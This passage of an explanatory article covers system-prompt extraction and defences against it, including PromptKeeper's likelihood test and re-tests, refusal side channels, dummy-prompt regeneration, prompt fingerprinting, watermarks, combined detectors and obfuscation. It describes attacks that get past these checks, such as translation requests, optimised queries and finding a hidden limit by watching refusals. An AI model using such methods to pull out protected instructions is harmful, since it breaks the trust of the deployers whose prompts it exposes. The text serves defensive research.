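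| $\alpha$ (share of leaks that pass) | Harmless replies that pass, $d = 4$ | Harmless replies that pass, $d = 1.33$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95% | 16% |
| 0.05 | 99% | 38% |
| 0.20 | more than 99.9% | 69% |
| 0.50 | more than 99.9% | 91% |

If the test separates leaks from harmless replies poorly, the shop can't fix the problem by choosing another $\alpha$. To let 91% of harmless replies through, it would also have to let half of the leaks through.

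Unequal standard deviations can also make a likelihood ratio test miss an obvious leak. Suppose the mean log-likelihoods of leaks centre on −0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.05, while those of harmless replies centre on −0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.15. A word-for-word copy might score −0.05, because the model assigns each word a probability close to 1. That score is so far above the usual leak that it is more likely under the wider, harmless distribution, so a strict likelihood ratio test would classify the copy as harmless. A developer can avoid this error by setting a single threshold and flagging every reply above it.

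### What happens to ordinary replies

The shop's prompt exists to change the assistant's replies. A reply about delivery times depends on the delivery rule, so it reveals some information about that rule. Under the strict definition, the assistant can avoid leaking only by answering as if it had no prompt.

The paper's derivation leads to the same problem. To make the leaking distribution easier to estimate, Jiang and colleagues approximate it with all replies the model writes with the prompt in place, across all realistic queries. At $\alpha = 0.05$, only 5% of those replies would pass. If the shop's assistant wrote 2,000 replies in a month, PromptKeeper would flag 1,900 of them and replace each with a new one written without the shop's prompt, so the prompt would shape only the remaining 100.

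In the paper's appendix, PromptKeeper instead builds the leaking distribution from replies to a single translation request, which the researchers expect to make the model disclose its prompt in several languages. It builds the harmless distribution from replies to an unrelated question, written without the prompt. The 5% therefore applies to replies that resemble those provoked leaks, not to ordinary answers written with the prompt in place, which belong to neither sample. How many of these ordinary answers trigger an alarm depends on how predictable they are.

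The paper's adherence test supports this reading. GPT-4 rated how well replies followed the system prompt, from 1 to 10. PromptKeeper combined high adherence with low leakage, which would have been very unlikely if it had replaced 95% of replies with ones written without the prompt. But adherence improved as $\alpha$ increased, so PromptKeeper must have been flagging some useful replies at lower values.

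Jiang and colleagues also used unusual questions in that test, which GPT-4 wrote so that a model would answer wrongly unless it had seen the prompt. In their example, the application writes search-optimised articles, and the questions include requests to play a song, give medical advice and design a logo. A good reply mostly has to decline or redirect the user. The scores show whether the assistant keeps to its role but provide little evidence about how well it writes articles.

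Each calibration sample also comes from a single type of request. The harmless sample consists of short example questions that a user might ask, which may be more or less predictable than an explanation of tent fabrics. The translation request is ambiguous. A model that took it literally would translate one short sentence without disclosing its prompt, so some of the supposed leaks used to set the cutoff might contain no leak.

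### Results on two small models

The main experiment used 79 real prompts from the GPT Store and two open models, Llama-3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3. The adversarial attack used 16 queries that asked for the prompt directly or asked the model to spell-check, summarise or translate it. The regular attack was output2prompt with its four harmless requests.

PromptKeeper was compared with three other defences. The query filter rewrites suspicious queries before the model answers. The added instruction tells the model not to disclose its prompt. The embedding check compares the meaning of each reply with that of the prompt and, like PromptKeeper, has the model answer again without the prompt if it finds a leak. The last row of each table shows how much an attack appears to recover when there is no prompt to recover, so a perfect defence would match that row. Token F1 measures shared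 words, and all scores are out of 100.

Adversarial queries:

| Defence | Llama: cosine | Llama: BLEU | Llama: token F1 | Mistral: BLEU | Mistral: token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 31.0 | 56.3 | 30.7 | 59.2 |
| Query filter | 89.3 | 23.0 | 48.8 | 25.3 | 52.4 |
| Added instruction | 90.0 | 31.9 | 55.6 | 29.2 | 56.6 |
| Embedding check | 78.7 | 8.1 | 25.7 | 9.8 | 30.9 |
| PromptKeeper | 73.1 | 1.2 | 13.2 | 1.4 | 16.7 |
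| No prompt | 73.2 | 0.3 | 12.6 | 0.7 | 16.2 |

The cosine similarities on Mistral follow the same pattern. They are 92.4 for the query filter, 93.4 for the added instruction, 80.2 for the embedding check and 74.0 for PromptKeeper, compared with 73.5 with no prompt.

Regular queries:

| Defence | Llama: cosine | Llama: BLEU | Llama: token F1 | Mistral: cosine | Mistral: BLEU | Mistral: token F1 |
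|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9 | 5.4 | 33.6 | 91.5 | 8.0 | 37.2 |
| Query filter | 90.9 | 5.5 | 31.9 | 91.6 | 5.3 | 33.5 |
| Added instruction | 89.0 | 4.5 | 31.5 | 90.6 | 6.9 | 34.3 |
| Embedding check | 89.1 | 5.0 | 31.2 | 89.7 | 6.4 | 33.8 |
| PromptKeeper | 85.0 | 2.4 | 24.5 | 86.8 | 5.3 | 27.8 |
| No prompt | 83.0 | 1.9 | 22.0 | 83.5 | 1.8 | 21.5 |

Against adversarial queries, PromptKeeper's scores were very close to the no-prompt scores on both models. The embedding check did worse partly because it used a model trained mainly on English, so a French translation of the prompt could get past it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a better embedding model might have done better. Six of the 16 adversarial queries asked for translations, which probably helped PromptKeeper because its leaking distribution was calibrated on the same kind of request.

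PromptKeeper was also the best of the four defences against regular queries, but it left more leakage there. By token F1, it removed 78% of the difference between no defence and no prompt on Llama and 60% on Mistral. The remaining leakage is probably real, because the cosine gap between PromptKeeper and no prompt is 2.0 points on Llama and 3.3 on Mistral, with an uncertainty of a little under one point. That uncertainty is calculated by treating the paper's margins of error as standard deviations. The paper calls them standard errors, but they must be standard deviations because some, such as 31.0 ± 27.1, are far too large to be standard errors for 79 prompts.

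This weaker result is unsurprising, since output2prompt combines 64 replies while PromptKeeper checks one at a time, and each may contain too little information to be flagged. The experiment also covered only requests for self-descriptions and similar lists, so it doesn't show how well PromptKeeper would work against a rival who asks the camping shop for dozens of prices.

The no-prompt row gives a baseline for the earlier reconstruction scores. output2prompt reached a cosine similarity of 83 on replies that contained nothing about the prompt, probably because it produces text resembling a typical GPT Store prompt whatever the input. Its score of 89.9 on real prompts is therefore less impressive than it appears.

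### A less favourable re-test

In June 2026, Yang and colleagues tested PromptKeeper on LeakBench, which pairs attack queries with harmless queries suited to each prompt's task. They used the official code with its default settings. GPT-4.1 scored, from 1 to 10, how much of the prompt leaked under attack, how useful the replies to harmless queries were, and how closely those replies matched the ones given without a defense.

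| Model | Prompt revealed (lower is better) | Usefulness | Match with undefended replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 2.58 | 3.99 | 4.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.85 | 5.57 | 5.82 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 2.53 | 4.45 | 4.73 |

The comparison has no undefended scores, so the reference here is four defences that only add text to the prompt. On Llama-2 and Mistral, those defences had leakage scores between 5.3 and 6.4, and PromptKeeper's were less than half as high. PromptKeeper's usefulness scores were also much lower, at 3.99 on Llama-2, compared with 7.1 to 7.6 for the other defences, and 4.45 on Mistral, compared with 6.0 to 7.1.

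PromptKeeper had its worst combination of leakage and usefulness on Llama-3.1. Its leakage score of 5.85 was no better than the 5.63 of the best of the four simple defences, and its usefulness score was at least 1.5 points lower than all of theirs.

Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of usefulness to false alarms. In their view, PromptKeeper assumes that harmless replies have similar log-likelihoods, but open-ended tasks produce a much wider spread. Many good replies then fail the test, and the application replaces them with replies written without the prompt. The same thing happens in the second worked example, where the distributions overlap and only 38% of harmless replies pass. Their explanation also fits PromptKeeper's calibration, which uses a single type of question and so can't represent the range of replies that a real application gives.

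The explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't establish it. It gives neither the false alarm rate nor the distribution of log-likelihoods for harmless replies. It also describes PromptKeeper as comparing replies with one harmless distribution, but the original method uses two. Since the researchers ran the official code, this may just be a loose description.

False alarms also can't explain the leakage on Llama-3.1, because a test that flagged too many replies would have kept leakage low. If a reply written without the prompt scores the minimum of 1 and every missed leak scores the maximum of 10, an average of 5.85 means that at least 54% of the attack replies passed with a leak. The share would be higher if the leaks were less complete. The same calculation gives about 17% for the other two models. All three figures are well above the 5% level at which Jiang and colleagues set PromptKeeper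 in their main adherence results. The most likely reason is that the leaks in LeakBench don't resemble the provoked leaks used to set the threshold, at least on Llama-3.1.

The original experiment found almost no leakage on the same Llama-3.1 model. The two groups used different prompts and attacks, and LeakBench includes attack queries produced by automated optimisation. An unnoticed difference in how they ran the code could also matter. The usefulness results conflict less than they seem to, because one group asked questions that mostly called for a refusal, while the other tested the application on its intended task. The second test is closer to what the camping shop's customers would experience.

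The shop can check for this problem before turning PromptKeeper on. It could compute the mean log-likelihood of each of 500 harmless replies from its logs, all written with the prompt in place, and count how many exceed the threshold. If 150 do, the assistant would answer 30% of honest customers without knowing the delivery rule. The shop should also check the threshold against leaks it has provoked in several ways.

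### Access, long replies and changing prompts

PromptKeeper needs the probability of every token in the reply, which many closed services don't provide. Jiang and colleagues suggest two workarounds but tested neither. The developer could estimate the likelihoods with a substitute model, or use the partial data that some services return, such as the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens. A substitute model would have to process the prompt, the query and the reply, adding computation that the original check mostly avoids. It might also assign a high probability to a reply when the original model did not, which would change the scores on both sides of the threshold.

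The method is also poorly suited to detecting a single leaked sentence, which is the camping shop's main worry. Suppose 15 tokens of a 300-token reply disclose the delivery rule. If those 15 average −0.05 and the others average −0.80, the whole reply averages −0.76, far below the cut of −0.56, so the method misses the leak. Scoring each sentence separately would help, but the shop would have to calibrate the cut for short passages, whose averages vary more.

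Short passages are also a problem in streamed replies. Jiang and colleagues say that PromptKeeper can test a reply repeatedly while the model writes it, at a slightly stricter significance level, and stop as soon as it detects a leak. The calculations are quick enough for this. But each test is another chance for a false alarm, and the first few words give too little data for a reliable average. The paper reports no experiment on streaming.

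Finally, the two distributions are specific to one prompt, so if an application inserts retrieved documents or customer details into its prompt, PromptKeeper has to estimate them again for each new version while the user waits. When an application switches between a few fixed templates, such as one for troubleshooting and one for billing, the researchers propose storing the distributions in advance. For prompts that change with every query, they suggest approximating the likelihoods with a smaller or compressed model, but note that someone would first have to verify that the substitute ranks replies in the same order as the original.

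## Responding when a leak is detected

When an alarm goes off, the application has to decide how to respond, because the customer is still waiting for an answer. Suppose a customer asks the camping shop whether a tent will arrive by Saturday, and a reply check flags the assistant's answer. The assistant may have recited the delivery rule from its system prompt, or it may only have mentioned a delivery time. The program can't distinguish these cases, so the shop has to choose one response for both.

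### Five possible responses

| Response | Cost to an innocent customer | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | No answer to a fair question | The reply came close to the protected text |
| Remove the matching passage | An answer with a gap, perhaps where the delivery time should be | Where the protected text was, and everything around it |
| Write a new reply without the real prompt | A slower answer that ignores the shop's rules | Little, if the new reply looks normal |
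| End the session | The whole conversation | The last message triggered a defence |
| Let the reply pass and alert a person | None | The protected text, but not that anyone noticed |

An application can let a flagged reply through when the secret has little value. One customer who learns that a shop pads its delivery estimates does little harm, and if two in three alarms are false, most of the replies blocked would be to honest customers. An employee can review the alarms the next morning. But the application should always block a reply that contains an access key.

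Removing a leaked passage works only if the detector can locate it in the reply. PromptKeeper gives the whole reply a single score, so it doesn't identify which words to cut. A text comparison does, but deleting only the matching words may leave part of the leak in place. If "five working days after payment" is deleted from "Delivery dates must be at least five working days after payment", the customer still learns that the shop has a minimum delivery time.

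Ending the session slows down an attacker who has to log in, but not one who can simply reopen the shop's chat window.

### How refusals disclose a secret

Jiang and colleagues showed the problem with refusals using an email-drafting assistant with a hidden 100-word limit. PromptKeeper uses token probabilities to test whether a reply depends on the prompt, and they changed it to return nothing when it detected a leak. They then had the model state guessed limits one at a time, across a range such as 20 to 200 words.

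The application repeated guesses that were far from 100 but returned nothing when a guess was close. This happened at every significance level tested, so an attacker could find the approximate limit without seeing it in a reply. The demonstration used only one prompt and one number, but any refusal that depends on the secret reveals something about it.

The camping shop's discount ceiling would be easier to find, since a shop is likely to choose 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25%. If the reply check blocks only the correct figure, five guesses are enough. The shop could refuse some harmless replies at random to hide which figure is blocked, but an attacker can repeat each guess until it is clear which one is refused most often.

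A better remedy is to make the refusal independent of the number. If the shop refuses every request to state a maximum discount, whatever figure the customer mentions, the customer learns only that the subject is off limits. Similarly, an input classifier built without access to the protected text can't reveal that text by blocking a message. A check that compares replies with the protected text carries more risk, because its refusals depend on what the text contains.

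Researchers had found the same weakness in defences for training data. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi et al., 2023) compares such side channels to error messages that help an attacker defeat secure encryption.

One example is a filter that stops a language model from reproducing its training data. If the model writes a passage of a certain length, the passage can't be in the data, because the filter would have blocked it. If the model fails to write a passage it would almost certainly produce without the filter, the passage is probably in the data.

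To test how far this goes, they built a filter that blocked any run of 20 tokens from the training data of GPT-Neo, a family of open language models. They then added 1,000 private keys to the filter's list. Their attack recovered about 90% of the keys, with roughly 340,000 queries on average. The models had not been trained on the keys, so the information must have come from the filter.

A check that blocks n-grams shared with the system prompt is the same kind of filter, but with a much shorter list. The shop would surely notice 340,000 queries but might not notice five.

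Session detectors can create a side channel too. AdvGuard can't link accounts that work together, and pooling every customer's queries would be an obvious fix. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a detector for image classifiers that pools queries and blocks any that resemble an earlier one. They submitted 2,000 images and identified without error the 1,000 that other users had already sent. A pooled detector for the camping shop could similarly let one customer learn what another had asked.

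### Writing a new reply from a dummy prompt

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the final reply should look the same whether or not the first reply leaked the system prompt. When PromptKeeper detects a leak, the model therefore answers the same query again with a dummy prompt in place of the real one.

To make the dummy, they ask the same model to draft a system prompt for a general chatbot. The draft contains only instructions that the model tends to follow anyway, such as to be polite and accurate. They then paraphrase it by hand until it is about as long as the real prompt, because they know of no reliable way to automate this step. A much shorter dummy might be recognizable as fake, for example if the service reports how many tokens it has processed. The dummy must also be in the same language as the real prompt.

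In the word-limit experiment, generating a new reply without the secret removed the pattern. The application repeated every guess, including those close to 100. A reply that states the correct limit then reveals nothing, because the attacker gets the same kind of reply for every other number. This works only if the application doesn't run a text comparison on the new reply, because the comparison would flag the correct guess again and bring back the refusal, even though the model wrote the reply without seeing the secret.

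If the model writes 20 words a second, a customer whose answer has to be rewritten waits twenty seconds for 200 words instead of ten. The extra computation grows with the share of replies flagged, from about 2% more text if the detector flags 2% of replies to about 30% more if it flags 30%.

The delay can be a side channel, since an attacker who times the replies can see which guesses take twice as long. Jiang and colleagues give no timings and don't discuss this risk. The shop could always write both replies at once and send one after a fixed delay, but that would double the computation for every query.

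The customer who asked about Saturday may also get a worse answer. Without the delivery rule, the assistant might promise the tent in three days, which the shop wanted to prevent. It might even have no indication that it serves a camping shop.

A compromise is to delete only the protected sentences from the real prompt. The prompt would still include the assistant's role, the delivery price and the shop's preferred tone. Jiang and colleagues didn't test this, and it would conflict with their definition of a leak, which covers any information about the prompt. But the shop has already decided that customers may see most of its prompt, so it has little reason to hide those parts in the new reply.

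Streaming makes the switch harder to hide because the customer has already seen part of the reply. Jiang and colleagues propose that the application replace the real prompt with the dummy as soon as it detects a leak, and let the model continue the same reply. If the text on the screen is "Delivery dates must be at least", the model has to finish the sentence without the rule in its prompt, and may make up a number. This keeps the real figure secret but could give an honest customer false information.

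### Can an attacker notice the switch?

The claim that nobody can tell the new reply from a normal one rests mainly on argument. The word-limit experiment supports it for a model that repeats a sentence, but the application's role hardly matters in that task. Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether people or a trained program could distinguish replies written with the real prompt from replies written with the dummy prompt.

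The questions used to measure how well replies followed the prompt suggest that users could often easily notice a change in instructions. For instance, the assistant that writes search-optimised articles is supposed to turn down a request for a recipe. If it suddenly supplies one, the user can guess that its instructions have changed. An attacker who notices the change learns the same thing as from a refusal and can restart the search for a hidden number.

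Less obvious differences may also add up. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, trained a program to judge whether two ordinary conversations come from the same chatbot. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a random pair from the same chatbot scores higher than a random pair from different chatbots. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

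In the main test, the two chatbots ran on the same model and differed only in their system prompts. The program had not seen any of these prompts in training. The AUC was 0.77 for a single pair of conversations and 0.94 when the program combined 50 conversations from each chatbot. The AUC was 0.93 on five public airline assistants.

A dummy prompt also replaces only the instructions and leaves the model unchanged, so these results suggest that an attacker might notice the swap. They don't test this directly, because White and colleagues compared whole conversations, while PromptKeeper may replace one reply in the middle. An attacker would have to trigger the detector many times to collect as much evidence. Deleting only the protected sentences from the prompt should make the change harder to notice, since the assistant keeps its role and style.

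### After a confirmed leak

Someone on the application's team should investigate the leak, whatever response the application sends to the user. They should first save the conversation, any retrieved documents and tool output, the versions of the model and the prompt, and the detector's score. A model's replies vary, so sending the same query again may not reproduce the leak. Few people should have access to this record because it contains the secret and may also contain personal details such as a customer's address.

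If the prompt contained a key or password, the shop should replace it at once, without waiting for the rest of the investigation. It should cancel the old one and ask the courier for a record of its use since the day the shop added it to the prompt.

The next step is to check that the disclosed text is genuine. Outside researchers have to infer this from consistent replies, but the shop can compare the text with the prompt in use that day. Text found on a website needs the same check, because the model may have made it up or recited the dummy prompt. A model can recite the dummy as readily as the real prompt, so an attacker who gets it repeatedly has good reason to think it is real.

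The shop should then search its logs for similar conversations. It should also replace any canary string (a marker planted to reveal copying) that it uses in more than one conversation.

The shop can't take back a disclosed rule, but it can make the rule out of date by lowering the ceiling from 15% to 12%. Changing the prompt also means updating the list of protected text and, with PromptKeeper, recalibrating. If a developer's secret is a carefully written character, replacing it takes more work.

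The incident is also a reason to review the rest of the prompt. A post on tianpan.co (2026) recommends asking what one would do differently if the prompt were already public. The answer might persuade the shop to let its pricing software choose each discount after all.

### Testing whether another service uses the prompt

The owner of a prompt may discover a leak only when a competitor's assistant starts to sound like their own. The owner can see that assistant's replies, but not its prompt, its token probabilities or even the name of its model.

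In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) developed a test for this situation. The owner sends 25 ordinary queries to both services, three times each. For each query $k$, the owner averages the embeddings of each service's three replies to get $\mu_k$ for their own service and $\mu_k^{*}$ for the suspect.

Two assistants that answer the same question will produce similar replies even if their prompts are unrelated. The owner therefore also collects replies written under an unrelated prompt from the same field, with average $\mu_k^{u}$, and computes the gap

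$$\delta_k = \cos(\mu_k, \mu_k^{*}) - \cos(\mu_k, \mu_k^{u}).$$

If the suspect's replies have a similarity of 0.90 to the owner's and the unrelated replies have 0.80, the gap is 0.10. The test classifies the suspect as a copy if the gap is positive for more than half of the queries.

The researchers tested this on four commercial models and eight sets of questions, using a reworded version of the original prompt as the copy. The average AUC was 0.876 when both services ran on the same model and 0.725 when they ran on different models. With different models, the average ranged from 0.845 when the suspect service ran on Claude to 0.665 when it ran on Qwen. Some of the failures came from a data loading error that paired contract instructions with unrelated reading passages.

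The choice of queries matters a great deal. A quiz question with one correct answer gets a similar reply under any prompt. Choosing the queries whose replies differed most between the original and unrelated prompts raised the AUC for different models by 0.12 on average.

Even a complete rewrite of the stolen prompt didn't hide it, as the AUC on the same model was still at least 0.889. Adding a single sentence that asked for a formal tone cut the AUC from 0.978 to 0.547, close to guessing, on a task with short answers, but made almost no difference on general knowledge questions. Chen and colleagues advise against using the test on anyone who is likely to know about it.

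A more basic problem is that the decision rule may accuse many innocent services. The paper puts the chance of detecting a copy with 25 queries above 99.9%, but gives no rate of false accusations. By its reasoning, the average gap for an innocent service is about zero. If the gap is also positive for half of the queries, the majority rule will wrongly identify about half of all innocent services as copies.

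The owner can demand stronger evidence by requiring a positive gap on at least 19 of the 25 queries. This would reduce the false accusation rate to about 0.7%, if the queries are independent. With the average success rate of 78.6% per query that Chen and colleagues report, the owner would still detect about 72% of copies. But an owner who tests 200 services, only one of which is a copy, will probably accuse one or two innocent ones. The researchers rightly recommend testing only a service that the owner already has reason to suspect.

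Even the stricter rule assumes that an innocent competitor's prompt is like the unrelated prompt, which does a different job in the same field (checking drug interactions rather than diagnosing, for example). But the camping shop's competitor also sells tents and may have written a similar prompt without copying. Its assistant's replies could easily be closer to the shop's than the unrelated prompt's replies are. Chen and colleagues didn't test this case, so a positive result may show only that two assistants do the same job.

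A permutation test controls the rate of false positives, but it tests for something else, namely whether replies under two prompts differ by more than chance. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes the general procedure. It starts with an equal number of replies under each prompt and a measure of how much the two sets differ. A program then shuffles the replies between the sets many times and counts how often the shuffled sets differ at least as much as the original sets. If that happens in only 3 of 1,000 shuffles, the original difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

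Such a result would show that two services behave differently, but a thief who ran the stolen prompt on another model would also produce a difference. If no difference appears, the owner might just have collected too few replies. The test could help clear a suspect known to use the same model, but it couldn't prove copying.

Before a leak occurs, an owner can plant a hidden watermark in the prompt that makes a model using it answer a secret query in a recognisable way. *PromptCARE* (2023) describes an early version that relied on token probabilities, which a competitor's chat window doesn't show. *PromptCOS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one that needs only the text of the reply.

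Their program adds a few tokens to the prompt and searches for a combination of prompt, secret query and short marker that makes the model repeat the marker in its reply to the query. Repetition helps because a model that misses the marker once may still produce it later. The program also adjusts some of the original tokens so that the prompt works badly if a thief deletes the added ones. To check a suspect application, the owner sends it the secret query and looks for the part of the reply most similar to the marker.

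The best-matching stretch matched 95% to 100% of the marker's characters with the watermarked prompt, compared with 4% to 29% with ordinary prompts. The watermark reduced accuracy on the prompt's normal task by at most 0.58 percentage points. A thief could damage the watermark by adding more than 12 irrelevant tokens or deleting more than two of the planted ones, but this made the prompt unusable.

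This is much stronger evidence than similar style, because an honest competitor has no reason to print the marker. However, Yang, Li and colleagues tested only models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. Planting the watermark also requires access to the model's parameters, which the camping shop wouldn't have with a closed commercial model. The method assumes that the thief uses a similar model and changes the prompt very little. A competitor who reconstructs the prompt from ordinary replies would probably never copy the planted tokens.

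## Combining detectors with other protections

An input classifier predicts whether an input is an attempt to extract the system prompt, and a reply check looks for disclosure of the prompt in the model's reply. The two detectors can give different results and both be correct, because an attempt can fail and a model can disclose its prompt without one.

### Which detector should fire

The camping shop wants to hide its rule that the assistant must never quote a delivery date earlier than five working days after payment. Four conversations cover the possible cases.

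| Customer's message | Assistant's reply | Input classifier | Reply check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the hidden instructions | Quotes the delivery rule | should fire | should fire |
| Asks for the hidden instructions | Refuses | should fire | should not fire |
| Asks why a tent can't come by Friday | Explains that it may not quote less than five working days | should not fire | should fire |
| Asks whether a tent is waterproof | Says that it is | should not fire | should not fire |

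Even a perfect classifier isn't enough to prevent leaks, because it would let through the customer's question about Friday. That question is harmless, like the requests for a self-description that Jiang and colleagues tested, so flagging it would be a false alarm.

A shop that checks only replies would miss the refused request. Someone could try to extract the system prompt fifty times without success, and the shop wouldn't find out until an attempt worked.

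Both detectors can fire on the same conversation only if the classifier records suspicious queries and lets them through. If it blocks them, the model never writes a reply to check, so the shop can't tell from the logs whether the reply check would have caught any leaks. To find out, the shop can send the blocked queries to a private copy of the assistant.

### The arithmetic of two detectors

Suppose attackers send 1,000 queries that would each cause a leak without protection. The classifier catches 71% of them, about the same share that LLM Guard caught of LeakAgent's queries in tests by Nayan and colleagues. Suppose also that the reply check catches 80% of the 1,000. Both rates must apply to the same queries, so we can't use the classifier's recall on all attempts, which include some that wouldn't cause a leak.

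The classifier stops 710 queries and lets 290 through. If the reply check does as well on those 290 as on the rest, it catches 232 of the resulting leaks and 58 reach the attacker. The combined recall is

$$1 - (1-0.71)(1-0.80) = 0.942.$$

But the leaks that the reply check misses may all come from queries that the classifier also misses. In that case, 200 of the 290 get past both, and the pair catches 80%, no more than the reply check alone. If the two never miss the same leak, the pair catches every leak.

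The recall of the pair therefore depends on $c$, the share of leaks the reply check catches among those the classifier let through:

$$\text{combined recall} = 0.71 + 0.29\,c.$$

This gives 94.2% when $c = 80\%$ and 80% when $c = 31\%$. A developer can measure $c$ by running the reply check on leaks that got past the classifier.

False alarms add up too. If the classifier flags 2% of harmless queries and the reply check flags 1% of harmless replies, together they flag 2.98% of harmless exchanges when their errors are independent. The figure can't exceed 3%, and it drops to 2% if the reply check's false alarms all occur in exchanges the classifier has already flagged.

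The shop could instead act only when both detectors fire. If the detectors' errors were independent, this rule would catch 57% of leaks and disturb 0.02% of honest customers. In a month with 100 leaking queries and 9,900 harmless ones, about 97% of alarms would be correct, compared with 24% when the shop acts on either detector alone. The errors wouldn't be fully independent, though, since a customer who asks about the shop's rules on delivery dates could easily set off both. The stricter rule suits a drastic response such as ending the session, but it requires the classifier to let suspicious queries through.

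### Why misses coincide

How often two detectors miss the same leak depends mostly on the form of the leak.

When a reply copies the system prompt word for word, a query classifier and a reply filter miss leaks for largely unrelated reasons. The classifier may miss a query because an automated search gave it strange wording, but the reply still contains the copied rule, so checking for 5-grams shared with the prompt will find it.

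Translation can defeat both detectors. A request and reply in Japanese may evade both a classifier trained mainly on English and a text comparison with a rule written in English. Both detectors also tend to miss prompts that are leaked in fragments or inferred from ordinary answers.

Even if misses are independent within each form of leak, they can be correlated when the leaks take several forms. In the following example, 80% of leaks are copies and 20% are translations.

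| | Copies | Translations | All leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | 80% | 35% | 71% |
| Text comparison | 95% | 20% | 80% |
| Both, with independent misses within each form | 99% | 48% | 88.8% |

The detectors' overall recalls are still 71% and 80%, but together they now catch 88.8% of leaks instead of 94.2%. An attacker who learns that translation works will use only that, and their combined recall will fall to 48%.

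For this reason, the detector with the higher recall isn't always the better second layer. Suppose the shop replaces the text comparison with a judge model that catches 75% of copies and 75% of translations. The judge's recall is five points lower, but the two layers together would catch 92.8% of leaks, including 84% of translations.

These percentages are invented. Nayan et al. and Yang et al. both compared complete defences one at a time, so their results don't show how often a classifier and a reply check miss the same leaks. Developers have to measure this on their own applications.

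### Adding instructions and training refusals

Several other protections either make the model less likely to disclose its prompt or replace the prompt with something useless to a thief. These protections don't detect leaks.

The easiest protection to add is an instruction not to disclose the prompt. Yang and colleagues tested four refinements from earlier research: scattering rare words around the prompt, putting a long meaningless passage in front of it, inserting a decoy prompt for attackers to find, and forbidding the model to quote more than a few words. *PSM* automates the search for good wording by repeatedly revising a short suffix to the system prompt. It uses the model's replies to reduce leakage while keeping ordinary answers the same, and it needs no access to the model's parameters.

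Results for added instructions vary widely. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) reports that one such instruction greatly weakened every attack tested, but none of the attacks had been designed to get past a defence. Das and colleagues also call instructions effective, based on attacks written by hand. By contrast, *Just Ask* (2026) tested commercial models with a simple prohibition and with a longer text describing the known kinds of attack, and even the longer text reduced extraction by only 18.4%. The paper treats this as the practical limit for prompt-based protection through a commercial interface, but two wordings are too few to establish a limit.

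An added instruction can also leak. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) appended a safety prompt to protect Gemma 3, an open model from Google, against a jailbreak made of many example exchanges. The model often repeated the safety prompt before answering.

The model's developer can also train it to refuse disclosure, by fine-tuning it on extraction requests paired with refusals. This requires access to the model's parameters and affects every application that uses the model. Yang and colleagues exclude it because a change made for one application could make others worse. Training also works best on attacks that resemble the training examples. According to *You Can't Steal Nothing* (2025), developers mainly teach models not to repeat their context when they recognise a known attack, which leaves the models open to new attacks. The paper's new attack worked on GPT-4o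 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are both now old.

### Disguising the prompt

A thief can't copy text that isn't in the model's context. Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, therefore replace the system prompt $s$ with a different prompt $s_{\text{obf}}$ that makes the model behave in the same way. They start from random tokens and search for the replacement that minimises

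$$\sum_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \ell(s, s_{\text{obf}}, u),$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is a set of typical user queries and $\ell$ measures how much the model's output differs under the two prompts.

In one version, the replacement consists of ordinary tokens. The program swaps tokens one by one and keeps the swaps that bring the outputs closer together. The search needs the model's parameters, but a developer can paste the resulting text into any system prompt field. The replacements disguised the original prompt poorly. For example, the one for "Reply with a pirate accent" contained "Speak pirate tone" among the gibberish. When Pape and colleagues penalised readable replacements, the model imitated the original behaviour less well, so a prompt made of words apparently has to contain some words about the task.

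The other version uses embeddings instead of words. An embedding is the list of numbers into which a model converts each token before processing it. Pape and colleagues optimise those numbers directly, and the resulting vectors, called a soft prompt, need not match any token. To use a soft prompt, the developer must be able to feed vectors into the model, which closed commercial services generally don't allow.

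On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models answer truthfully, replies under the soft prompt had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 to those under the original prompt. Two sets of replies under the original prompt had a similarity of only 0.80, because a model's replies vary, and replies without a prompt scored 0.73. In further tests, an attacker who could only send queries recovered nothing meaningful, but one attack with full access to the model and the vectors recovered single words.

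Most of the prompts in these tests were only about ten tokens long and set a task, a style or both. A long list of rules is harder to replace. If none of the typical queries is about delivery, the search for a replacement may drop the five-day rule. If the replacement keeps the rule, the assistant will still follow it, so a competitor can infer it from enough delivery estimates.

*ProxyPrompt* (Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues, 2026) also disguises the original prompt by replacing it with a proxy. According to *Just Ask*, the proxy is a soft prompt, which the developer optimises over 50 passes through a set of representative queries. This again requires access to the model's parameters and a way to insert vectors.

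A language model processes its input in a stack of layers, each passing lists of numbers to the next. *You Can't Steal Nothing*, by Yang and colleagues, describes SysVec, a method that encodes the effect of the system prompt as a vector and adds it at the middle layers, so the context contains no system prompt text for the model to repeat. The developer needs access to those layers every time the model answers. The report on the Gemma 3 experiment offers some independent support for this idea by recommending changes to the model's internal numbers where a leaked safety prompt would matter.

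### Strengthening an instruction with learned tokens

AREA, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, leaves the original prompt in place and makes the model pay more attention to an instruction not to disclose it. When a model writes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, that determines how much it influences the new one. Yang and colleagues measured the share of attention that goes to the defensive instruction rather than to the attacker's query:

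$$\text{DAR} = \frac{A_{\text{def}}}{A_{\text{def}} + A_{\text{adv}}},$$

where $A_{\text{def}}$ and $A_{\text{adv}}$ are the average attention on the tokens of each text. They ran 200,000 combinations of prompts, queries and defensive instructions on each of three models. The share was typically lower in successful attacks than in failed ones, from the first token of the reply. They call this "attention drift".

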